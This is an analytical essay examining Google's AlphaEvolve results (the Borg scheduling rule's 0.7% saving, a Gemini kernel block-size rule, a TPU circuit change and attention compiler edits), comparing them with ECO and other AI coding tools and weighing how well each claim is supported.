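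Google's rule uses only processor and memory figures, so it can't account for how long a job is likely to run. Ling and colleagues reduced stranding among Google's virtual machines by predicting how long they would run, so AlphaEvolve's rule probably missed some possible savings.

### Why Google preferred code to reinforcement learning

Google had considered reinforcement learning for the same task and run trials of AlphaZero on Borg by June 2023. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's code performed better than a deep reinforcement learning approach and was easier to understand, debug, predict and install.

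Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, described the performance difference less favorably in Sequoia Capital's interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He said that a reinforcement learning agent "might get better results" at scheduling, but that a neural network would then decide which job goes to which computer, and "if something breaks, then you don't know how you debug this thing." The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Kohli was explaining why his team had begun searching for programs and may not have had a particular test in mind. Google reported that AlphaZero cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19% in its trials, but it has published no side-by-side comparison with AlphaEvolve's rule, so the performance claim is hard to assess. The practical argument for the rule is stronger, because an engineer can read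 the formula and see why machine C came last for job 1, which would be much harder to work out from a network with millions of adjustable numbers.

Google does accept some machine learning inside Borg. Ling and colleagues describe a system that puts a trained model, a set of decision trees, directly into Borg's program. The model only predicts how much longer a virtual machine will run, which typically takes 9 microseconds. An algorithm written by people then uses the prediction to choose the physical machine it runs on.

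### From the simulator to the 0.7%

AlphaEvolve started from the packing rule Borg was then using. A simulator scored each candidate on past snapshots of the jobs and machines across Google's fleet. Google had used tools of this kind for years. Verma and colleagues describe one called Fauxmaster, which contains a complete copy of the code for Borg's central controller and can load a saved state of a real group of machines. Engineers used it, for instance, to find out how many more jobs of a certain type would fit. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether AlphaEvolve's simulator was built on Fauxmaster.

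The team then tested the winning rule on recent data that the search had not used. Evolved packing rules need such a test. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) cites a benchmarking study in which many rules evolved with language models did well only on problems close to those they had evolved on. Google's rule seems less prone to this problem than most. Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's workloads, but the formula contains no tuned numbers and gives all four terms equal weight, so it has few ways to fit the quirks of one set of snapshots.

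The new rule beat the old one on the unseen data, and Google installed it across the fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

They don't explain how they made those measurements. The measurements compare the new rule with what the old rule would have done, but once the new rule runs everywhere, no machines are left on the old one for comparison. Google could have compared the fleet before and after the change, or kept some machines on the old rule for a while. A before-and-after comparison would be weaker, because the jobs and hardware also change over time, and those changes could easily hide an effect of 0.7%.

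A third possibility is that the measurement itself was partly a simulation. According to Ling and colleagues, Google measures stranding among its virtual machines by taking the real state of the machines and simulating adding a typical mix of new virtual machines until no more fit. Whatever is still free at that point counts as stranded. By this measure, one percentage point less stranding can be worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. It's also unclear how Google combined processors and memory into a single percentage.

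Novikov and colleagues also don't specify the old rule, calling it only the existing heuristic in production. It may have been derived from the 2015 hybrid, or it may have resembled Waste Minimization, the method that Ling and colleagues say replaced best fit for virtual machines several years before their paper. Waste Minimization is designed to leave free space in shapes that match the jobs Google expects. A 0.7% gain over a method that sophisticated would be more impressive than the same gain over a simple one.

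Google also gives no error range, and an average can hide large differences between workloads. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for deciding which requests to admit to a batch of work on graphics processors. Rules tuned for the average beat first-come, first-served by about 30% but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams, mostly short ones, because they turned away small requests to wait for larger ones that never came. Over the worst 5% of streams, the average loss was 9.2%.

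In the same study, the task most like Borg's was packing virtual machines, using data from Microsoft's cloud. Rules tuned for the average still improved on the old rule over the worst 5% of cases, though by less than rules designed with bad cases in mind. That is some reassurance about Borg. Some of Google's clusters may have gained much more than 0.7% and others nothing, but a serious loss in many of them seems unlikely, since Google kept the rule for over a year.

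On balance, the 0.7% is believable, because it is well below the 3–5% gain over best fit that Google reported for the 2015 hybrid, and because the team saw similar results in the simulator and the live fleet. However, Google is the only source for the figure. Google Cloud repeats the average in its marketing, while the one-year update that Novikov and colleagues published in May 2026 covers newer infrastructure projects and gives no new figure for the rule.

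### When Google installed it

The only evidence for the date is the phrase "over a year" in the announcement by Novikov and colleagues, published on 14 May 2025. Google must therefore have had the rule in production before the middle of May 2024, which makes the disclosure lag at least twelve months. The lag was probably less than two years, because people rarely describe something close to two years as "over a year", but Google has not given the exact date.

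The model is also unknown, but it was almost certainly older than the Gemini 2.0 models named in the white paper, since those models came out at least seven months after the rule was in use. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, ran on Codey, a coding model from the older PaLM 2 family. The early AlphaEvolve could have used Codey or one of the first Gemini models.

It may not have differed much from FunSearch in other ways either. Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch was limited to functions of 10 to 20 lines of Python and could improve only one score at a time. The scheduling rule fits within those limits, since stranding can serve as a single score. Kohli also names data-center scheduling among the practical problems that led his team to build FunSearch. The simulator might have been too slow for FunSearch, which needed each test to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Otherwise,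 the rule did not require the larger programs or stronger models that Google presented in May 2025.

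## Changes to training kernels, chip circuits and compiler output up to May 2025

AlphaEvolve's three other results inside Google concern the programs and chips that run AI models. Safeguards matter more here because an error in a kernel or a circuit could make a model's arithmetic wrong, whereas an error in the scheduling rule could only waste capacity. Outsiders can test the seven-line scheduling rule themselves, but Google has published no code for these three results, so outsiders can only check whether the reported figures are consistent with each other.

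### Block sizes for a Gemini kernel

Google's engineers write kernels for its TPUs in Pallas, which *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes as a language for writing hardware-aware kernels in Python. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts the matrices into blocks, and one of the decisions in writing it is how large to make them.

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and computes the answer one square block at a time. For each block, it loads the matching rows of the first matrix and columns of the second from the chip's large, slow memory. If the blocks are 128 values wide, the kernel loads every value 32 times (4,096 ÷ 128). If they are 512 wide, it loads every value 8 times. The number of multiplications stays the same, but the chip spends less time waiting for data with the larger blocks.

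The blocks have to fit in the fast memory. Jouppi and colleagues list 128 megabytes of fast memory per chip for Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, against 192 gigabytes of slow memory. The blocks should also suit the chip's matrix multiply unit, a grid of multipliers and adders, so a size that works well on one chip can work poorly on the next. The grid was 128 cells wide up to TPU v5p and is 256 wide in Ironwood for the usual 16-bit numbers. A block 300 values wide would take three passes on the older grid, with the last pass about a third full. On Ironwood it would take two, with the second about a sixth full.

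Novikov and colleagues list other complications, such as the memory that neighboring operations need, extra steps merged into the kernel, and quirks of the compiler. They describe two usual ways to choose a block size. In autotuning, software searches for the fastest block size for one matrix shape. This interrupts researchers' work because they have to repeat the search every time they change a shape. Alternatively, an expert writes a rule that gives a block size for any shape, which is slow and requires deep knowledge of the kernel and the chip.

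AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule of the second kind. The team automatically collected the matrix shapes people at Google were using with the kernel and split them in half. During the search, the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with shapes from the first half. The team kept the second half to test whether the finished rule worked on shapes the search had not used.

Holding out half the data for testing is a reasonable guard against overfitting, though both halves came from the same users. The test would not show how well the rule works for a future model with very different matrices.

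As a safeguard against errors, the search could change only the block sizes, not the multiplication itself. Any way of dividing the matrices gives the same product, apart from tiny rounding differences when the chip adds numbers in a different order. A bad rule would therefore slow the kernel without making its results wrong. Google had limited the scheduling rule in a similar way.

### The 23% and the 1%

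Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23 of the time, or about 81%, so it saves about 19%. If *f* is the share of training time that the kernel took up before the change, then

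*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

*f* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053

The result is rough because "1%" is rounded. If the true saving were between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share would be between about 3% and 8%. If "23% faster" meant 23% less time, the share would be 4.3%.

A share of about 5% is believable. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes up far more of training time, but this was one kernel among several. Further work on the kernel could shorten training by at most about 5%.

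The calculation assumes that the 23% is an average weighted by running time, but Novikov and colleagues don't say how they averaged. A simple average over shapes could be misleading. Suppose the kernel spends 10% of its time on one shape, which becomes 40% faster, and 90% on another, which becomes 6% faster. The simple average is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 8%, so the kernel would have to take up about 13% of training time to produce a 1% saving. Novikov and colleagues also don't say whether the 23% comes from the held-out shapes alone.

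It's also unclear whether Google measured the 1% or calculated it from the kernel's speed. Novikov's phrase to VentureBeat, "translated into 1% end-to-end savings," could mean either. Measuring it would have been fairly easy because training repeats nearly the same step many times, so engineers could time some steps with the old rule and some with the new one. That makes the 1% easier to verify inside Google than the 0.7% from scheduling, which depends on what would otherwise have happened across a whole fleet of machines.

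AlphaEvolve's rule was compared with one that experts had written, not with autotuning. Autotuning, which searches for the best block size for each shape, might have matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's rule, but it would have to repeat the search for every new shape. Part of the 23% may therefore reflect how much room the old rule left for improvement.

A 1% cut in training time matters to a company that trains very large models. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that each percentage point of productive time can mean days of training at the largest scale. "Days" seems a little high for a single run, since 1% of a three-month run is about 22 hours, but the saving applies to every chip in the run and to every later run that uses the kernel. The 1% can't simply be added to the 0.7% from the scheduling rule, because the 1% is a share of Gemini's training time and the 0.7% is a share of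 the whole fleet's resources.

### Weeks or months of engineering time

Google also reported a saving in engineers' time, but gave two different figures for the earlier effort. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues compare "several months of dedicated engineering effort" with days of automated experiments. In the announcement, they put the old effort at "weeks". Several months could be five or ten times as long as a few weeks. The two texts may refer to different amounts of work, such as a whole kernel and a single round of tuning, but neither text explains how the estimate was made.

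The "days" may also leave out the time it took to build the system that collected the shapes and timed the kernel. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether they counted that work. Leaving it out matters less if engineers can reuse the system for the next kernel or chip.

If they can, the time saved could eventually matter more than the 1%. Each new TPU generation needs new block sizes, and the chip runs slower than it could until engineers find good ones. A search that takes days would shorten that period.

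Novikov and colleagues call the result a novel case of Gemini optimizing its own training. It is the clearest of the four examples of self-improvement, but they describe the gains so far as moderate and say that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

They report that the rule was in production by May 2025, but not when Google installed it or which Gemini models it helped to train.

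### A TPU circuit with fewer bits

Engineers usually rewrite a chip's Verilog description many times to make the circuit smaller, faster or more power-efficient. Novikov and colleagues say this takes highly skilled people months. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit from the matrix multiply unit.

Small savings in this unit can add up. Ironwood has four grids of 256 by 256 cells for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 262,000 cells per chip, according to Jouppi and colleagues. If every cell contains the circuit, a saving of one bit would be repeated in all of them. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether every cell contains it.

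AlphaEvolve's change removed unnecessary bits. Google has not shown the code, but an invented example illustrates the idea. Two 8-bit numbers can each be at most 255, so their sum is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits. If the Verilog description sets aside 12 bits for the sum, three of them are always zero. An engineer can delete the wires and storage for those three bits to save space without affecting any result.

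Unlike the block-size rule, a Verilog edit can make a circuit give wrong answers. Removing one bit too many from the sum above, for example, would give wrong answers only for large numbers. Novikov and colleagues therefore required the final version to pass "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. The white paper's acknowledgments list four people who verified and validated the results in the TPU design. Chip designers have software that can prove two circuits equivalent for every possible input, but the white paper doesn't specify whether they used it here.

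Novikov and colleagues also don't give figures for the area or power saved, and the benefit to the finished chip may have been close to zero. They acknowledge that synthesis tools, the software that turns Verilog into logic gates, had independently caught the same improvement. Such tools routinely remove logic that can't affect the output, so the unnecessary bits would probably have disappeared anyway. AlphaEvolve made the change earlier, in code that engineers read and edit. Novikov and colleagues present it as a demonstration of what the system could do at that stage of the design.

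This caveat appears in the white paper but not in the announcement, where Novikov and colleagues mention only the removal of the bits, the verification and the upcoming chip. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported the same day that AlphaEvolve had helped improve the design of Google's next TPUs. Seven months later, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) made a stronger claim in Google's marketing, writing in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the design of our next-generation TPUs" by discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits. They refer readers to the white paper, which describes one circuit and reports no time saved on the chip's design.

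The circuit was written in Verilog, which settles one doubt about AlphaEvolve. Two weeks after the white paper came out, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it and questioned the claim that the system could work in any programming language, because he found no sign of experiments outside Python (*Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Kohli also named Verilog as a language in which AlphaEvolve can search.

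Google has not named the chip that contains the change. It is probably not Ironwood, because Google unveiled Ironwood in April 2025, a month before it described AlphaEvolve's circuit as part of an "upcoming" TPU. Google's later article on Ironwood mentions AlphaChip but not AlphaEvolve. The eighth generation, announced in April 2026, fits the timing better, given how long an AI chip takes to develop. However, neither Vahdat nor Gupta and Mugazambi mention AlphaEvolve when describing it. In May 2026 Google again credited AlphaEvolve with a circuit in its next-generation TPUs, without saying which generation.

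### Compiler output for an attention kernel

The third case concerned attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh the other words in a text when it processes each word. Google's version is a kernel written in Pallas that follows a widely used method called FlashAttention. Ordinary code around the kernel prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Google's XLA compiler then translates the kernel and the surrounding code in several stages, each adding more detail.

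Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit the text that XLA produces at these intermediate stages. They write that this was hard because XLA's developers intended the text for debugging, not editing, and because the compiler had already optimized it. The evaluator measured the total running time of the kernel and the code around it.

The work covered one configuration, which matched a model that ran at large scale on GPUs. Novikov and colleagues don't name the model, but they say it was used for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Any saving would therefore have come from serving users rather than from training.

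An edit at this level can change any part of the calculation, so each candidate had to give the same results as the original code on randomly generated inputs. Random tests catch most errors quickly but can miss rare ones. If an edit gave a wrong result on one input in a million, a test with 1,000 random inputs would miss it 99.9% of the time. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

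This combination lets a search run quickly without relying on random tests for the final decision. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that his team had not put a person in the loop during AlphaEvolve's searches and that most of the evaluators were programs. Experts reviewed the circuit and the attention code at the end, when there was only one version of each to check.

The kernel became 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster. (In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues give the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5%.) The gain for the two together must lie between those figures, depending on how the running time was divided. If each had taken half the time, the new total would be

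0.5/1.32 + 0.5/1.15 ≈ 0.81

of the old one, which makes the whole about 23% faster. Attention is only part of a language model, so the model itself would have gained less. For the Gemini kernel, Google reported the effect on the whole of training, but it gave no such figure here.

The gain may also be hard to keep. Engineers who change the source code have to run the compiler again, and the new output won't contain AlphaEvolve's edits unless someone adds them to the compiler or rewrites the source to match. Novikov and colleagues mention that the optimizations could be added to existing compilers, but they don't say that anyone had done so. The announcement also refers to "future savings". In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria included the scheduling rule, the Gemini kernel and the TPU circuits in a list of AlphaEvolve's successes at Google, but not attention. They may have left it out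 to keep the list short, but the omission would also fit with Google never having put the faster version into use.

### What Google did not report

Davis found the practical results impressive but wrote that the white paper gave too little information to evaluate them in depth. He asked the team to publish how much human time and computing they had used and how many attempts with different settings they had made, for failures as well as successes. The white paper gives none of these figures for the three cases.

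Novikov and colleagues describe four successes on Google's own systems, but their most important omission is how many other kernels, circuits or programs they tried. For mathematics, they report that they tried more than 50 problems, matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. Four successes in five attempts on Google's systems would suggest that an AI company could find many more such gains quickly, while four in a hundred would suggest that the remaining gains are rarer and more expensive to find.

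Google's overall gain depends partly on how much computing the search used. A search that times thousands of candidates on TPUs uses chips that could otherwise train models. For a kernel that runs throughout Gemini's training, a 1% saving would very likely free up many times more computing than the search used, but a circuit change that other software would have made anyway might not make up for the computing spent finding it.

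### What was in use by May 2025

There is good evidence that Google used AlphaEvolve's work internally for a year before the announcement only in the case of the scheduling rule. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues write that they had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across data centers, hardware and software "over the past year". That would be true even if Google had deployed everything except the scheduling rule in the last few weeks before the announcement.

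The release of Gemini 2.0 is weak evidence for the other dates. Google began releasing those models in December 2024, so if the version of AlphaEvolve described in the white paper found the rule for the Gemini kernel, the rule was probably less than six months old when Google announced it. But Google can use its models before it releases them, and the white paper doesn't specify which models AlphaEvolve used for each problem.

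The table shows what Google had reported about each result by 14 May 2025.

| Result | Status | In use since | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | Running across Google's whole fleet | Before mid-May 2024 ("over a year") | At least 12 months |
| Block-size rule for a Gemini kernel | In production, used in training Gemini | Not stated | Unknown, possibly under six months |
| TPU circuit | Part of the design of an upcoming chip | Chip not yet in use | None if use begins when the chip runs; unknown if it begins when engineers adopt the change |
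| Attention kernel for GPUs | Tested and confirmed correct, no deployment stated | Not applicable | Not applicable |

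## What Google told the public during the year of internal use

Between spring 2024 and the announcement on 14 May 2025, Google reported several uses of AI on its own software and chips. One was ECO, a code-improving system that may have saved as much computing as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. Google published a detailed paper on ECO two months before announcing AlphaEvolve. An attentive outsider could have known that language models were already saving capacity in Google's data centers, but not that one of them had helped write a scheduling rule for Borg.

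### Clues to the scheduling rule

The best clues were Google's 2023 descriptions of the AlphaZero trials on Borg and of FunSearch's packing rules, both published before AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule existed. Anyone who had read both could have guessed that Google would try evolved packing rules on Borg. Kohli confirmed the link between FunSearch and data-center scheduling in his interview with Sequoia Capital, after the announcement.

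Google spoke publicly about AI in its infrastructure during the year. In 2024 its engineers described the trained model inside Borg that predicts how long virtual machines will run, and in September the AlphaChip team published its addendum.

In prepared remarks to investors on 29 October 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, mentioned "important work inside our data centers to drive efficiencies" (Pichai, 2024). His example was AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search. Google had cut the machine cost of each such query by more than 90% in 18 months, which he attributed to "hardware, engineering, and technical breakthroughs". He did not credit AI with any of these savings or mention an algorithm found by a language model, although Borg had been using AlphaEvolve's rule for at least five months.

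This silence is weak evidence that Google was hiding something, because the rule was probably too minor to mention on an earnings call. In April 2025 Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion on capital expenditures that year, according to CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025). If a tenth of that went to the ordinary processors and memory that the rule helps to fill, a 0.7% saving would be worth about $50 million, compared with Alphabet's first-quarter revenue of $90.2 billion.

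### The share of new code written by AI

In October 2024, Pichai told investors that more than a quarter of Google's new code was AI-generated and then "reviewed and accepted by engineers". Alphabet's executives had already mentioned in July that engineers were using AI for coding, according to an investment blog, The Fifth Person (2024). In Fortune, McKenna (2024) presented the October figure as an answer to critics who accused technology companies of promoting AI on earnings calls without showing any effect on productivity or savings.

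Google has updated the figure several times. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the two most recent values.

| Date | AI-generated share of new code |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% |
| April 2025 | More than 30% |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| April 2026 | 75% |

It isn't always clear what the percentage measures. Pichai gave the second value on Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), on 24 April, less than three weeks before the AlphaEvolve announcement. CRN reported it as the share of employees who accept code suggested by AI. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported it both as the share of code written with AI's help and as the share of code changes that include AI suggestions. These measures could give very different numbers. If every employee accepted one short suggestion a week, the share of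 employees would be 100% but the share of code would be close to zero. Pichai more likely meant the share of code, since he was updating his October figure.

Even a well-defined share of AI-written code is weak evidence of how much faster a company is working. Suppose that in October 2024 Google's engineers wrote 75 lines of code for every 25 that AI wrote. The AI share could then have risen to 75% in two ways. The total could have stayed at 100 lines, with AI taking over 50 of the 75 that engineers used to write. Or engineers could have kept writing 75 lines while AI wrote 225, tripling Google's output of code. Some of the extra code might be useful, and some might be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

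Engineers also spend much of their time on things other than writing code, such as deciding what to build and finding out why something broke. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI does a quarter of it, the engineer saves 7.5% of the working week, minus the time spent checking the AI's code. So the number was not really a rebuttal to the critics McKenna described.

In 2026, Pichai talked to investors about speed instead. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that engineers were directing teams of autonomous agents and building "at a faster velocity", but he gave no figure. Three months later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by having models restructure its code. Time saved on a whole project is more informative than a share of code, but this was one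 project that Google picked, the team had not finished it, and the two years were presumably Google's own estimate.

### ECO

In March 2025, *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) described the Efficient Code Optimizer, a system that searches Google's C++ code for known kinds of waste and uses a language model to fix them.

The team began with about 55,000 past commits (recorded changes to the code) in which Google's engineers had made programs faster. They then categorized the wasteful habits that these commits had corrected. One common habit is adding items to a vector, a list stored in a single block of memory, without first reserving enough space. When the list outgrows its block, the program has to find a bigger block and move everything into it. If the block starts with room for one item and doubles each time, a list that grows to 1,000 items moves ten times, and the program copies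 1,023 items in total. One extra line that reserves 1,000 places at the start avoids these moves.

Most of Google's billions of lines of code hardly affect the company's computing bill. To find the code that does, ECO uses a profiler, which continually samples what programs across Google's fleet are doing. ECO picks out functions that use a lot of processor time and searches them for code that resembles the old mistakes. A version of Gemini Pro 1.0, further trained on Google's code, writes the fix. The fix then has to pass automatic tests and a review by the engineers responsible for that code. A small team runs ECO, chooses which kinds of waste to target and writes the prompts.

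AlphaEvolve tries thousands of programs to solve one problem, whereas ECO takes fixes that engineers already know and applies them in thousands of places. On a small test program that copied data unnecessarily, an expert's fix made the program 3.59 times as fast, while the typical fix from ECO's model made it at most 1% faster. In a 2026 revision, *ECO* concedes that people still write better fixes but argues that this matters less than how much code the model can cover.

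Lin and colleagues give detailed results for three categories of waste:

| Category | Fixes generated | Share put into production | Normalized cores saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary copies of data | 4,959 | 47% | 331,000 |
| Repeated lookups in a table | 1,421 | 15% | 125,000 |
| Vectors with no reserved space | 4,035 | 57% | 618,000 |

Lin and colleagues report that about 6,400 commits across all categories saved more than 2 million normalized cores in a year, or over 500,000 per quarter. A normalized core is the computing that one processor core supplies on a particular reference machine, which lets the team add up savings from different kinds of hardware.

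The total has since become less certain. In the revised version, the team puts the savings at "several hundred thousand" cores, which doesn't fit its table, where the same three amounts still add up to about 1.07 million. The team may have switched to a more cautious method of counting or to a quarterly figure.

How Google measured these savings is clearer than how it measured those from AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule. Google's services adopt new code gradually, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. The ECO team uses the profiler to compare the spread of each commit with changes in the resources the affected code uses. Other changes released at the same time could still distort the result, but a fix that cuts one function's running time by several percent is much easier to detect than a 0.7% change across a whole fleet.

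Lin and colleagues also report failures, while Novikov and colleagues reported none for Google's own systems. More than 99.5% of the commits that reached production stayed there, but over half the fixes in the three categories never reached it. Human reviewers rejected about a third of all the fixes in those categories, and about a fifth failed the tests. In one case, according to the revised version, a reviewer replaced a correct fix from ECO with one that used so much more processor time that Google had to undo the replacement.

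The fixes were also cheap. The team estimates that 10,000 commits would cost about $3,000 in model use, even at the 2026 price of Google's most expensive model. Testing and review add to that cost, but the team says the extra load on people and machines was negligible.

Google took about a year to report ECO's fixes, roughly as long as it took to report AlphaEvolve's rule. Lin and colleagues report savings in every quarter "over the past year", so ECO must have been in production by about spring 2024, a few months after Google released Gemini Pro 1.0 in December 2023. Google was therefore putting ECO's fixes into its data centers at roughly the same time as AlphaEvolve's rule.

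### Code migration

In April 2025 Google's researchers described another internal tool in *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google*. A migration is a change that developers have to repeat throughout existing code, for instance when they adopt a new framework or upgrade a component that many programs depend on. The work is tedious and can take years. The tool finds the places that need changing, and a language model helps developers make the changes.

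In migration work, AI-assisted tooling generated over 70% of the code changes, and developers' effort fell by 50%. The share of code AI writes can therefore overstate the effort it saves. The gap is probably wider in ordinary programming, because migration is so repetitive that it suits AI unusually well. The 50% also depends on how long the work would have taken without the tool, which is hard to measure because nobody would do the same migration twice.

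A year later Google reported a much larger gain. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, agents and developers working together completed one complex migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor cautioned that such time comparisons are nearly impossible to check.

### What the different figures show

The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't show how much AI saves the company, because even a tiny share can save a lot. ECO changed about 25,000 lines in a code base of billions, and AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is seven lines long. Neither would have visibly changed the percentages that Pichai gave investors.

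The 0.7% figure that Novikov and colleagues report for the scheduling rule is more useful because it can be compared with other ways of getting more computing. As an illustration, a 0.7% gain would equal about ten days of growth if Google's fleet grew by 30% a year, or about four days if it doubled every year. The rule saved Google a good deal of money, but by this measure it could hardly have changed how soon Google built its next model. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time is more relevant to AI progress, though it doesn't include the time researchers spend deciding what to train.

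ECO's savings are harder to interpret because Google reported them as a number of cores and doesn't publish the size of its fleet. If ECO saved two million cores, it gained Google more than the 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's rule only if the fleet has fewer than about 286 million cores. If ECO saved 500,000, the fleet would have to be smaller than about 71 million cores.

### What was public on the eve of the announcement

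The table sorts Google's self-applied gains by how much an outsider could have known on 13 May 2025.

| Gain | Visibility | What outsiders could know | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip layouts in TPUs | Public | The method, the number of layouts and the reduction in wire | The effect on the finished chips |
| ECO | Public since March 2025 | The method, the cores saved and the rejection rates | The share of the fleet saved |
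| Code migration tool | Public since April 2025 | The share of changes from AI and the effort saved | The effect on Google's engineering as a whole |
| AI-generated code in general | Partly visible | The share of new code | The effect on the speed of work |
| Borg scheduling rule | Partly visible | Google could evolve packing rules and had tried AI on Borg | That an evolved rule was in use, and the 0.7% |
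| Gemini kernel, TPU circuit and GPU attention kernel | Not visible | General interest in using AI for such work | The results themselves |

Someone at Google may have mentioned one of the hidden results in a talk or interview. If so, the mention attracted little attention, since VentureBeat described AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as having been "quietly" at work.

Outsiders who read the ECO paper would have had a fair idea of how much computing Google was saving with language models, but would probably have misjudged how. ECO's model repeated fixes that Google's engineers had made before. Little in the public record suggested that Google's models were also finding new rules that beat its experts' rules, or that Gemini was helping to speed up its own training.

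## The May 2025 announcement and what has been learned about AlphaEvolve since

When Google announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, outsiders could check its mathematical results with a short program. They could not check the gains in data centers, chips and model training, which depended on measurements only Google could make. Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product and reported more internal improvements, still without saying when it began using them.

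### What Google released

Google published a blog post, a white paper and an online collection of mathematical results. It did not release AlphaEvolve, the data-center simulator or the records of its fleet. Kohli told Scientific American that the system needed too much computing to offer free on DeepMind's servers. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues promised early access for selected academics.

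One of AlphaEvolve's two best-known mathematical results is on the kissing problem, the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. A program can check this by confirming only that all 593 centers are the same distance from the central sphere's center and that none of the 175,528 pairs of centers is closer together than that distance.

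The other result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Saving one multiplication can add up, because a program can multiply large matrices by repeatedly splitting them into 4 × 4 grids of blocks. Matrices that are 4,096 numbers wide can be split six times, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since (48/49)⁶ ≈ 0.88.

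Davis, the computer scientist who reviewed the white paper, doubted that either result mattered much. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so on matrices of ordinary numbers the new method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications, more than Strassen's 49. For the spheres, mathematicians had proved only that the maximum is at most 868, so raising the best known number from 592 to 593 narrowed the gap by 0.36%. He also objected that the team had listed only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, leaving out more than 37 others "to avoid clutter".

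Novikov and colleagues gave no reason for announcing AlphaEvolve in May 2025 rather than a year earlier. Kohli came closest when he said he hoped the announcement would encourage researchers to suggest problems for the system, but that doesn't explain why Google waited. My best guess is that the team waited until it had more to publish. In spring 2024 it had a scheduling rule that FunSearch might also have found, and by May 2025 it had a more general system and a set of mathematical records.

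### The reception

The scientists Scientific American interviewed mostly discussed the mathematics. Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light called the paper "quite spectacular" and thought AlphaEvolve was the first system based on general-purpose language models to make new discoveries. Huan Sun of Ohio State University preferred to stay skeptical until people outside Google had tested it. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at Oxford, expected it to help only with the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems to solve with code. He planned to wait for an open version because Google could change or withdraw its own.

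Journalists took more interest in the savings. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* called the 0.7% saving from the scheduling rule a "staggering efficiency gain at Google's scale". Romero (2025), in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, found the percentages unremarkable but saw the start of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better version of itself. AlphaEvolve was improving Gemini's training and the chips used for it, and Gemini in turn writes AlphaEvolve's programs. He suggested that this was why Google's models had improved so much recently.

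A 1% cut in training time is far too small to explain that. Romero also credited the 1% to the new matrix multiplication algorithm, but the saving came from a rule for choosing block sizes. Outsiders can check the algorithm but not the training time, so this mistake makes the 1% look better supported than it is.

Davis, at the other extreme, wrote that AlphaEvolve was no more an agent than a desk calculator, and that most of its advances over FunSearch were what one expects from the next version of a program. But he found the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable.

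Romero and Davis disagree less about the facts than about what this feedback loop will lead to. Gemini helped speed up its own training, but the gains would build on each other only if each one made the next easier to find. A training run that is 1% shorter does little to help AlphaEvolve find another improvement.

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model classify every edit in 121 runs of four open systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common kind of edit was tuning, which adjusts numbers in a program without changing its design. The edits most likely to raise the score were of other kinds, such as adding an outside software library or changing the program's structure. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

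Those runs lasted only 100 steps each, and AlphaEvolve may behave differently over thousands. Google's own results include both kinds of change. The scheduling rule has no tuned numbers, while the block-size rule is used only to choose a few numbers well.

### What outsiders could test

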